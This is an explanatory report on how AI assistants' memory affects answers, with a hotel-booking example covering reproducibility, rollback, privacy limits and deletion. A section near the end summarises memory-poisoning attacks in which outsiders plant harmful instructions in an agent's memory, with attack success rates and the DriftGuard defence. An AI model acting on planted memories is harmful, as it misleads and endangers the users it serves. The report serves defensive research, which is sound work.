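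Gulaya also tested a document of about 7,000 tokens that describes recurring patterns in how a person reasons, similar to a long user profile made of reflections. Gulaya works at Base Layer, which developed the software that writes these documents, and so has an interest in the outcome. The members of Al-Tawaha's and Feng's teams all work at universities.

Adding the document raised the average scores of three of the four memory systems in at least one setup, but never raised Supermemory's. The document helped with questions that required interpretation, but often made answers worse when a retrieved fact was enough.

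The scoring makes these gains hard to interpret. A refusal scores 1 and a wrong prediction scores 2, so a model can gain a point by guessing instead of refusing. The model hedged or refused in 41.2% of answers when it had no information about the person, but in only 0.4% when it had the document and every extracted fact. Some of the improvement may therefore come from greater confidence. The correct document raised the average score by 0.35 points, and a randomly assigned document about someone else raised it by 0.15, which suggests that part of the benefit does not depend on information about the individual.

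More confidence isn't always useful in an assistant. If a detailed profile made the traveller's assistant more likely to guess the date of the Leeds meeting instead of asking, the assistant might book a hotel for the wrong night.

In a follow-up on three of the authors, an agent built with Letta that edited its own memory scored higher than Base Layer's document. This result goes against Gulaya's commercial interest, so bias is unlikely to explain it. But Gulaya added the comparison after the main study, and three people are too few to show that self-managed memory is generally better for predicting users.

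## Can a past answer be reproduced once the memory has changed?

Suppose the booking assistant chose the cheapest hotel in Leeds in March, and in June the firm asks an engineer to find out why. The engineer could attempt three tasks. Replaying the answer means producing it again from the text the model received in March. Rebuilding the memory means recovering every record in the store as it stood that day, which would also show what the assistant would have retrieved for other requests. Restoring the assistant means making it behave as it did in March, even for new requests, which requires those records as well as the model and software that acted on them.

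### Replaying an answer from its log

The surest way to reproduce a past answer is to save it. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, agent software that records every event in an append-only log, including each model reply and tool result. When a developer replays a run, the software reads the saved replies instead of calling the model again. Nakajima's example, a company-research task with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, is therefore identical in every replay. Nakajima, who built the software, doesn't claim that a new live run would match the recorded one.

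The saved tool results are as important as the replies. By June, a hotel search would return different prices and vacancies, so even a model that behaved identically might book a different hotel.

A saved answer shows what happened, but not which remark caused it. To find the cause, an engineer can fork a run in ActiveGraph, which copies the log up to a chosen event and lets the agent continue from there with one thing changed. The engineer could remove the remark about the cheapest hotel from the March context and see whether the booking changes. However, the model generates new answers after the fork, so a single different answer could be due to chance. The engineer would have to run both the original and altered contexts many times and compare how often the agent books each hotel.

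Many logs leave out something that a replay needs. *RegenHarness* (2026), which describes software for controlling robots, lists these needs as the original context, the options under consideration, the configuration, the model's outputs and any randomness. Its software does not yet capture all of these everywhere. *L3M* (2026) prevents one kind of omission by computing the model's entire input from the log, so any text that reached the model is in the log.

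### Why identical inputs can give different answers

If the engineer reruns the model instead of reading the saved reply, the answer can change even when the context is the same. One reason is that the software picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely next token, which should remove the randomness.

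In practice, the same input can still produce different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers, so an answer can depend slightly on how busy the server is.

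These differences are usually tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, and all the text after that may differ. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

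The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs chosen at random would match word for word at most 7.8% of the time. Many of the differences may have been trivial, since both descriptions of the birthplace are correct, but the test did not measure how many changed the meaning. For a hotel booking, the risk of a different choice is greatest when two hotels suit the request almost equally well.

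The company then changed the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This change makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports slowdowns mostly between 25% and 45% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. A different chip or software version can still change the numbers, so the engineer would also need the chip and software used in March.

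### Rebuilding a store of original text

With verbatim retrieval, the engineer can rebuild the March store by taking every record saved up to that date. This doesn't require a model to reproduce its earlier output, so the rebuild is exact if the log is complete and unaltered.

A log that developers describe as append-only may still be rewritten. *When Agents Need to Consolidate Memories* (2026) examines a system that lets agents resume each other's work from a shared history. One of the system's repair routines rewrites the whole history file, without a backup, when it finds records that lack certain labels. It then labels those records with the current workspace, which may not be the one they came from.

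The search also has to return the same passages as before. Large stores often use approximate search, which saves time by comparing the request with only the most promising part of the store. Setting up such a search involves random choices, which could make its results vary. Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested this by building several kinds of search index five times each from the same vectors. With the random choices fixed, every kind of index returned the same documents in the same order each time, even when the work was split across four machines.

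Wang, Tallent and colleagues repeated 100 searches after adding about 1,980 documents to a collection of 7,920. On average, about 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in the same relative order. This is roughly what one would expect if the new documents, which made up 20% of the larger collection, were as relevant as the old ones. An engineer who reruns the Leeds search in June must therefore exclude everything saved since March to get the same results.

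Changing the embedding model had a larger effect. When the researchers ran the same searches with three different models, any two of them shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results. A company can also update an embedding model without renaming it. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that OpenAI offers no dated version of its text-embedding-3-large model. Storing the vectors along with the text protects the old passages from such updates, but the engineer also needs the vector of the March request.

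Live products may be much less stable than these controlled tests suggest. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) repeatedly put the same questions to an AI search service for Reddit. Two runs of a question used identical sources in 41.8% of cases, and in only 24.6% for small communities. In small communities, 74.8% of answers were nearly identical when the sources matched, compared with 0.01% when they didn't. Reddit is not a private memory store, and new posts could explain some of the variation. Still, the result suggests that saving the retrieved text would remove most of the uncertainty about why two answers differ.

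### Rebuilding a store that a model wrote

Profiles, reflections and self-managed notes are harder to rebuild from the raw conversations, because a model has to write them again. Suppose each update has a 98% chance of coming out materially the same as the original. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. If the updates are independent, the chance that 50 of them all match is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

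If a model rewrites a profile every day and a replay has a 98% chance of matching each rewrite, the chance of matching every rewrite for a year is 0.98³⁶⁵, or about 0.0006. For a 95% chance of matching 50 updates in a row, each update would need to match about 99.9% of the time.

Independence means that one update matching doesn't change the probability that the others match. Real updates probably aren't independent, because each starts from the profile that the previous one produced. An early difference can carry into later updates, although a later update can also remove it. A shared cause, such as a newer model writing the updates, could affect all of them at once.

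If matches at different updates are not independent, a 98% match rate at each update is compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.98 that all 50 match. The probability would be 0.98 if the same 2% of rebuilds went wrong at every update and the rest never did. It would be 0 if every rebuild went wrong at exactly one of the 50 updates.

A mismatch doesn't always affect the answer. If the rebuilt profile describes the traveller's taste in films differently but keeps the condition about who pays for hotels, the Leeds booking may be the same. The engineer would also need to run the updates on their original schedule, since Zhang and colleagues found that the same experiences produce different memories when the schedule changes.

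Saving the result of each update avoids all of this, because the engineer can then look up the March profile instead of having a model write it again. Khemani's ChatGPT profile had almost 4,000 tokens, or roughly 16 kilobytes of text, so a copy for every day of a year would take about 6 megabytes. Privacy is probably a better reason than storage space not to keep every version.

### What each design has to log

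For any of the designs, replaying an answer requires the full context, the tool results, the model version, its settings and the answer itself. Rebuilding the store requires different records for each design:

| Design | What the log must contain | Can the raw conversations alone give an exact rebuild? |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim retrieval | Every passage with its vector, the dates of additions and deletions, and the search settings | Yes, with the same software and no deletions |
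| User profile | Every version of the profile and when it took effect | No |
| Reflection | Every conclusion, its importance rating and supporting records, and when each record was last retrieved | No |
| Self-managed memory | Every version of every note, and every call to read, search or edit them | No |

The retrieval times matter for reflection because retrieving a record in Park and colleagues' design makes it count as recent again. With only a log of writes, an investigator would recover the right sentences but could rank them in the wrong order.

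For self-managed memory, the engineer needs the log of calls as well as the notes, because the model might open different files in a rerun than it did in March.

### Versioned stores and background rewriting

Anthropic provides some of these records to developers who use its Managed Agents service. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, every change to a memory creates a version that later edits don't alter. Each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the memory, and which user, service account, API key or agent session made it, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*. The session record also includes the agent's memory reads and writes.

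To rebuild the March store, the engineer would take the latest version of each memory written by that date and leave out any that someone had already deleted. The service has no command to restore an old version, so the engineer would have to copy the old text back.

The service may delete versions of a memory after 30 days, so the version the agent used for a booking in March may be gone by June. The service always keeps the recent versions of a memory that is still in use, so a note that rarely changes can have a much longer history. If the agent edits the hotel note after every trip, its older versions are more likely to be deleted. Anthropic advises developers to export versions they want to keep for longer.

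Developers can also redact an old version, which removes its text but keeps the record of who changed it and when. This lets them remove a leaked password or comply with a user's deletion request. Afterwards, nobody can fully rebuild a store that contained the deleted text unless a copy exists elsewhere. Reproducibility therefore conflicts with a user's wish to have something forgotten.

Background rewriting can preserve the earlier store. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a process that reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a separate new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The process never modifies the original, so the developer can compare the two stores and discard the new one. An engineer can also check what Claude read before it changed a line, because the transcript of the rewriting process remains available.

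Running the process again might produce a different store, but the engineer can use the saved store. The main danger is that a developer deletes the original after switching to the new one, which would also delete all the original's versions. Archiving the original instead keeps it as a read-only store.

### Going back to an earlier memory

Returning a live assistant to an earlier state is harder than inspecting that state, because later information can remain elsewhere. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoMem* that Google's Agent Development Kit can rewind a session, but the rewind doesn't restore information kept at the user or app level. An agent returned to an earlier point in a conversation could therefore still have access to something it learned after that point.

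Google's Vertex AI service can restore an individual memory to an earlier revision. If the engineer restores only the hotel rule, the assistant might combine the rule from March with a home address from June, even though the two were never stored at the same time.

ChronoMem instead saves a snapshot of the whole store after every write. When a user asks to undo something, it searches descriptions of the changes for the right version and makes that version the only one the agent can read. Su and colleagues report that agents then answered questions as if the later updates had never happened, and did so substantially better than agents that relied only on prompting or retrieval. The search could still choose the wrong version, but an engineer can avoid this by specifying the version number. A rollback also doesn't undo actions outside the memory, so the hotel booking would still stand.

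### When the visible instructions change back

Tallam tested what happens when a developer reverses a visible change but leaves the memory in place. The agent's self-description, the text that tells it how to behave, originally asked for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. An edited version asked for short, decisive ones. While the edited version was active, the agent received user messages and decided which to store. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memory.

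The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The larger GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the agent's answers to five workplace problems showed the decisive style, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 |
| Edited | Accumulated | 7.0 |
| Original again | Accumulated | 5.4 |

Restoring the original description reversed only about a third of the change. The share that remained was (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

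The users' messages had asked for the same style, which makes this result less surprising. One message told the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". An agent with the original description might have stored and followed that request too, but the experiment didn't test this. The result may mostly show that agents keep following stored preferences, which is the purpose of memory.

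In a second experiment, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered ten workplace questions three times each. To avoid relying on a judge, Tallam used two distance measures to compare each answer with one the same model gave with the original description and no memory. Edit distance is the share of characters that would have to change to turn one answer into the other. Embedding distance is one minus the cosine similarity of the two answers' vectors. The table shows the distance after the original description returned as a share of the distance before it returned.

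| Model | Edit distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

After the original description returned, about four-fifths of the drift remained by embedding distance, and nearly all of it by edit distance. Tallam gives more weight to embedding distance because edit distance also rises when two answers differ in length, and the lengths changed a great deal. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters at first, 318 with the edited description and memory, and 575 once the original description was back.

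The experiment doesn't show that memory preserved the edited behaviour. It had no condition that restored the original description and also cleared the memory, and Tallam acknowledges that any extra text in the context might have had a similar effect. The memory consisted of 50 short technical questions and answers Tallam had prepared in advance, so it couldn't contain anything the agent had learned under the edited description. Its short answers probably led the models to write short answers too.

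Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the remaining distance. Tallam compared the original answers only with themselves, which gives a distance of zero by definition. Two separate runs with the original description and no memory would probably have differed, as the 80 answers about Feynman suggest. Both models were also small, and larger ones may respond differently.

An engineer who wants the March behaviour back should therefore restore all the text that reached the model then, including the instructions and the memory. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the same model with the same settings and text would be as likely to give each answer as it was in March, apart from the small numerical differences.

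### When a different model reads the same memory

If the company has replaced the model since March, restoring all the text is not enough to reproduce the answer, because two models can act very differently on the same memories. Dabas and colleagues found this with tool-drift.

Clearer records might reduce such differences. For example, "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off" leaves open whether the client has signed, so two models may assume different things. In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting records before storage makes models agree more. They generated 176 artificial memories and gave them to three models from different families in three forms: the original text, a version that made conditions and dates explicit, and a version that also made the user's emotions explicit. They scored how closely the models' answers agreed,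 from 0 to 1.

| Form of the memory | Agreement on facts (172 memories) | Agreement on emotions (86 memories) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.730 | 0.682 |
| Conditions made explicit | 0.739 | 0.700 |
| Conditions and emotions made explicit | 0.735 | 0.732 |

The rewriting made no detectable difference to agreement on facts. The full rewrite seemed to improve agreement on emotions (p = 0.010), but correcting for six comparisons lowered the significance threshold to 0.0083, so the improvement could be due to chance.

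The test may have been too small to find a real effect on facts. Vadnere and Lonarkar estimate that they would need 10 to 15 times as many memories to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. They also didn't measure how often the same model gives different answers when it answers twice, so an agreement score of 0.73 doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from changing the model.

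### What an outside auditor cannot obtain

An outside auditor has access to far less information than the company's engineers. With a user's permission, the auditor can read the user's conversations and saved memories, as Dash and colleagues did with donated data. The auditor can also read ChatGPT's memory summary, which OpenAI warns may be incomplete, and ask ChatGPT to print its instructions, though the printed text may contain errors.

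These sources don't include the exact profile on the day of the answer, the passages the search returned, the model's exact version and settings, or the size of the batch the server was processing. Anthropic's version history covers stores in a developer's own workspace, so an auditor can't use it to see the memory behind someone else's chats in a consumer app.

The auditor can't replay the March answer or rebuild the March memory without these records, but can estimate how the assistant tends to behave. The auditor could, for example, create 20 new accounts, repeat the traveller's conversations in each, and ask for the Leeds hotel. If 14 accounts get the cheapest hotel, the assistant's estimated rate of choosing it is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 90%.

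That would suggest that the original booking was not a rare accident, but it wouldn't show which remark caused it. The company may also have changed the model or the memory process since March, in which case the estimate describes only the current assistant. A copy of the context saved with each answer would give the auditor much stronger evidence, and the user could choose to share it. But the copy would also contain private information and instructions that the company may prefer to keep secret.

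## How can the influence of memory be limited, and at what cost?

Developers can strictly limit what memory supplies to a model, but they can only estimate what the model will do with it.

### Hard limits and statistical estimates

A hard limit is a rule that ordinary code enforces every time, such as "the profile contains only these ten fields" or "the assistant uses no memory for medical questions". If the code works, the limit holds even for requests that nobody has tested.

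Testing the assistant and counting its failures gives a statistical estimate. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) describes such tests, which checked whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations or make Claude too accommodating.

Such tests leave some doubt even when the assistant passes all of them. An assistant that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). A perfect score on 300 tests rules out failure rates well above 1%, but not smaller ones. The result also applies only to the model tested and to requests like those in the test.

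A hard limit on memory doesn't guarantee good answers. If a profile can hold only "cheapest", "mid-range" or "near the client" as a hotel preference, the model gets no other information about hotels from memory, but it may still misapply that preference. To guarantee that the assistant never books an unapproved hotel, the firm has to check each booking, for example against its approved list.

### A profile with 59,049 possible states

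Suppose the booking assistant's profile has ten fields with three permitted values each. The profile then has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states, and a developer can list them all. At ten seconds per answer, testing one request in every state would take about a week. Testing 100 kinds of request, with 20 runs of each to allow for randomness, would require about 118 million answers.

Testing every pair of values takes far fewer test profiles than testing every combination of all ten fields. Ten fields form 45 pairs, and each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 405 value pairs. One profile sets all ten fields and covers 45 value pairs, so the developer needs at least nine profiles, and 18 are enough.

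To build a set of 18 test profiles, the developer can start with a table of nine profiles that covers every pair of values for any two of four fields. The developer numbers the table's four columns, one per field, from 1 to 4 and gives each of the ten real fields a different two-digit code made from these numbers. In the first nine test profiles, each real field copies the column given by its first digit, and in the other nine, the column given by its second digit. The codes of any two real fields differ in at least one digit, so all nine combinations of their values appear in at least one half of the set.

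The case for testing pairs comes from studies by NIST, the US standards institute. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors cause most software failures. Pairwise testing can miss failures that need more factors, and NIST has seen some that need as many as six. For example, the booking assistant might choose badly only when the profile combines a strict budget, a preference for cheap hotels on private trips and a rule about staying near clients. Ten fields have 3,240 combinations of three values. The 18 profiles can include at most 2,160 of them, so at least a third would remain untested.

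Covering larger combinations takes more tests. For five fields with three values each, the software vendor SigmaZone gives 11 tests to cover every pair of values and 37 to cover every combination of three.

Pairwise testing would also miss many failures that occur only some of the time. In ordinary software, the same inputs usually trigger the same fault, but a language model might misread a profile in only 10% of runs. A single test would miss that problem 90% of the time. The 18 profiles also don't cover different requests, so the developer would have to test all 18 again for each kind of request.

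Free text is far harder to test, even with a size cap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a profile of 100 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could list all the sensible ones.

A profile with fixed fields loses any information that has no field. If the developer had not created separate fields for private trips and client visits, the profile would have only one hotel preference for both. The assistant could then repeat the mistake of booking the cheapest hotel for the client meeting in Leeds.

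### Limits at each stage

Developers can set limits at the write, read and use steps.

| Stage | Limit | Designs that allow it | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Fixed fields | User profiles, and self-managed memory if the save function accepts only those fields | Details and conditions that have no field |
| Write | Size cap | All four | Older records, or conditions cut from a summary |
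| Write | Excluded topics | All four, with a filter before storage | Help that depends on those topics |
| Write | Approval before consolidation | User profiles, reflection and self-managed memory | Time, and recent changes until someone approves them |
| Read | Separate store for each project | All four | Useful facts from other projects |
| Read | Recency window | Any design that keeps dated records | Old rules that still apply |
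| Read | Relevance filter | Any design that retrieves separate records | Useful records that the filter misjudges |
| Use | Answering without memory | All four | All personalisation for that request |
| Use | Sending the case for checking | All four | Time, including the checker's |

Code can fully enforce fixed fields, size caps, separate stores, recency windows and answering without memory. Excluding a topic is harder to enforce. A program can recognise a card number by its format, but a model usually has to judge whether "I can't eat bread" is about health. Because the model can misjudge, the exclusion isn't guaranteed, even if the company states it as an absolute rule.

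Requiring a person's approval before consolidation lets them reject a faulty summary while the original records still exist, though they may overlook a condition that the summary omits. Leaving the decision to a model is a weak substitute. In tests by Liu and Zhao, models accepted most of the unsupported records. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable gain from letting a model choose when to consolidate.

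Some direct evidence supports a recency window, since short-term memory kept violations flat in the comparison of eight designs by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. The window has to run from the date of the original remark, not the date of the record, because a profile rewritten yesterday can still contain a remark from last year. Whichever date is used, the traveller's assistant would eventually lose the firm's rule about client visits, even though the rule hasn't changed.

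Relevance filters keep old memories available but can leave out relevant ones. In the harder tool-drift cases, for example, a filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories. Filters also can't select parts of a profile that is supplied whole unless the software first splits it into separate statements.

### Separate projects and chats without memory

A company can remove a limit when it updates its product. When Anthropic expanded Claude's memory feature in October 2025, each project had a separate memory. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a project now also uses memory from chats outside projects, and those chats can use the project's memory. The August 2026 version of the page still described separate memory spaces.

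Claude doesn't use one project's memory directly in another, but a remark from one client's project could reach another client's project indirectly if Claude used it in an ordinary chat and saved it there. To keep a project fully separate, users have to turn off "Use account memory". ChatGPT has a project-only setting that blocks references in both directions, according to OpenAI.

Users can also turn memory off for a single Claude chat before they send the first message. Claude then doesn't use memory, search past chats or save anything from the chat to memory. But the chat stays in the user's history, and Claude can still find it in later searches from other chats. Claude doesn't include incognito chats in those searches.

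ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories, but they can use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes a regular chat and can affect later answers. OpenAI also allows limited use of safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off, so those answers may differ from what ChatGPT would say without any memory.

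The cost of a chat without memory is that the traveller has to explain again who pays for client visits.

### A monitor that checks retrieved text

Turning memory off for every request would remove its benefits along with its risks. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that tries to identify the requests where memory would cause harm. It can do this before the model answers because memory causes a violation only when the retrieved text is unsuitable.

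The monitor first identifies the people and attributes in the request and in each retrieved record. A mismatch, such as the same illness but different patients, is a warning sign. The monitor also uses similarity scores, the age of the records and the number of sources, then predicts whether the answer would contain a memory-induced violation.

The researchers measured recall, the share of violations that the monitor caught, and F1, which combines recall R with precision P. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct. Their figures imply the precision, because

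F1 = 2PR / (P + R), so P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1)

| Setting | Recall | F1 | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical practice | 0.970 | 0.692 | about 0.54 |
| Registrar's office | 0.984 | 0.573 | about 0.40 |

The precision figures are approximate because the researchers averaged recall and F1 over eight memory designs. By these figures, about 46 of every 100 warnings in the medical practice and about 60 of every 100 in the registrar's office were false alarms.

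The researchers' over-strict judge also produced the labels used to score the monitor. If the shares that the human reviewer confirmed (62% and 29%) also apply to the warnings scored as correct, only about a third of the monitor's warnings in the medical practice and an eighth in the registrar's office identified real violations.

False alarms would probably make up an even larger share of warnings in everyday use, where violations should be rarer than in these tests. If a fifth of the medical test cases were violations, the monitor's precision implies that it raised false alarms on about 21% of harmless requests. At that rate, an office where 1% of requests would lead to a violation would get about 10 correct warnings and 206 false alarms per 1,000 requests.

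Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that, after a warning, the software could remove the suspicious records, answer without memory or send the case for verification. A person would need about seven hours to check those 216 warnings at two minutes each. Answering without memory would be quicker, but 206 people would needlessly lose useful context. The researchers measured how well the monitor predicts violations, but not how useful the answers remain after any of these steps.

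Even so, this monitor did better than the six alternatives tested. Two of them applied detailed US privacy rules for health or student records but had lower F1 scores than the monitor in both settings.

### Testing what each memory changes

Outsiders can also plant memories, so limits tested only without such attacks may not withstand them. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that estimates how each retrieved memory would change an agent's behaviour.

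To collect training data, the researchers ran an agent from the same point with one memory either unchanged or rewritten by a language model to remove suspected harmful instructions while keeping useful facts. They compared the two runs to see whether the rewrite changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a rule violation or allowed the task to succeed. They made each comparison three times and used the majority result.

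Repeating this for every live request would take too long, so they trained a smaller model to predict the four effects before the agent acts. If any predicted risk for a memory reaches a set threshold, a larger model rewrites that memory.

In tests combining three sets of tasks with three kinds of planted memory, attacks succeeded in 20% to 77% of cases without a defence and in 3% to 6% with DriftGuard. In all nine combinations, agents using DriftGuard also completed more of their intended tasks, by about 5 to 45 percentage points. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, compared with 6.19 seconds for the fastest alternative.

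A defence like this may raise false alarms. In separate detection tests with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, as the agent, the warning threshold flagged 10% of harmless memories.

| Benchmark | Harmful share of retrieved memories | Harmful memories caught | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | about 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | about 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | about 19% |

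The precision is low because most retrieved memories were harmless. Out of 1,000 memories from MPBench, for example, the detector would correctly flag about 23 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 96 harmless ones.

A false alarm may do less damage here than in a system that deletes flagged records, because the rewrite is meant to preserve useful content. But when the researchers lowered the threshold towards zero, the system rewrote nearly every memory and the agents' task success collapsed.

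Pan and colleagues tested DriftGuard only against planted memories, so their results don't show how well it would handle an ordinary remark used in the wrong situation. The traveller's request for the cheapest hotel in Leeds contains no harmful instruction, so the rewriting model would probably leave it unchanged. The training method also alters one memory at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only when two memories appear together. The researchers don't guarantee that the defence will work in new settings or against new attacks.

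### A proposal to control every update

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM). The paper describes how the framework's parts should work but reports no experiments.

SSGM would compare a proposed memory update with a protected set of core facts and reject it if it contradicts them. When reading from memory, it would return only fresh records that come from a trusted source and that the user has permission to see. It would also keep an unchangeable log of the original observations and regularly use it to correct the working memory.

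The write rule could reject genuine changes. If "Lives in London" were a core fact, the traveller's move to Bristol would contradict it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give a change of address as an example. The rule could also accept the misleading summary "Prefers the cheapest hotels", which might contradict no core fact.

To measure freshness, they use the formula

w = exp(−(Δt / η)^κ)

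Here Δt is the time since the system last retrieved the record, and η and κ control how quickly its score falls. With η set to 90 days and κ to 1, a record last retrieved 180 days ago scores about 0.14. If the cutoff were 0.2, the assistant would no longer use the firm's hotel rule after six months without a client visit, even though the rule was still in force.

Lam and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for correcting memory from the log. If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error after T updates is at most Tε. If the system corrects the memory every N updates, the total error is at most Nε plus whatever error a correction leaves behind. Over 1,000 updates with a correction every 20, the limit falls from 1,000ε to 20ε plus that remainder.

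The argument assumes that every correction keeps the remaining error within a fixed limit. In practice, a model might have to interpret the log and rewrite the memory, and it could make the same mistake again. The framework also measures error by comparing embeddings. Yadav found that contradictions can score as high on similarity as restatements, so a low error might not mean that an important rule had kept its meaning.

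The SSGM paper predicts, but does not test, that SSGM will limit the growth of errors, reduce leaks between users without hurting task performance, and slow down writing to memory. It also warns that keeping linked records consistent becomes harder as a store grows.

### Sensitive topics

Anthropic's rules on sensitive topics limit what Claude writes to memory. Anthropic said in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that, by default, Claude does not save information about health, race, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or similar subjects.

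Users can choose to include these topics, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something about one of them. The choice applies only to new information. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved. Claude still excludes some information, including government identity numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks to save it.

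Keeping the setting off by default protects privacy but can make answers less useful. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can account for in meal plans only if it remembers this. A user who leaves the setting off has to mention the allergy each time they ask for a meal plan.

The rule also covers only saved memories. Claude can search past chats separately, so it might still find a health remark in an old conversation. To prevent that, the user can turn off past-chat search or use an incognito chat.

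OpenAI leaves more of this choice to the user. It warns that sensitive information may enter its memory if users share it with ChatGPT, and recommends an unpersonalised temporary chat for anything they don't want ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI turns off the newer memory system by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated workspaces.

### Hiding and deleting information

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option is a statistical limit. OpenAI says the option reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the original source. If the traveller used it on his preference for cheap hotels, ChatGPT might stop mentioning the preference but still be influenced by it when making a recommendation.

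Deleting information from an assistant's memory can take several steps because it may be stored in more than one place. OpenAI advises users who want to remove a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information. They may also need to remove the information from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deletion can take time to reach every part of the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

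Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete past chats. If a user turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history. Claude's pause option, by contrast, keeps existing memories but doesn't use them, and conversations held during the pause don't enter memory later.

Claude's older memory system wrote a daily summary and removed deleted conversations from it within 24 hours. The newer system saves separate topics, which gives users more direct control because they can read and edit each one. But deleting a conversation no longer removes the topics saved from it, so users have to delete those themselves.

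Conclusions drawn from deleted remarks can also raise legal questions. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, explain that European data protection law requires personal information to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. California law also gives people a right to correction, and treats inferences used to profile them as personal information. If the traveller lived in California and the law covered the company, he could have grounds to challenge a stored conclusion that he "is frugal", even after deleting the remark it was based on.
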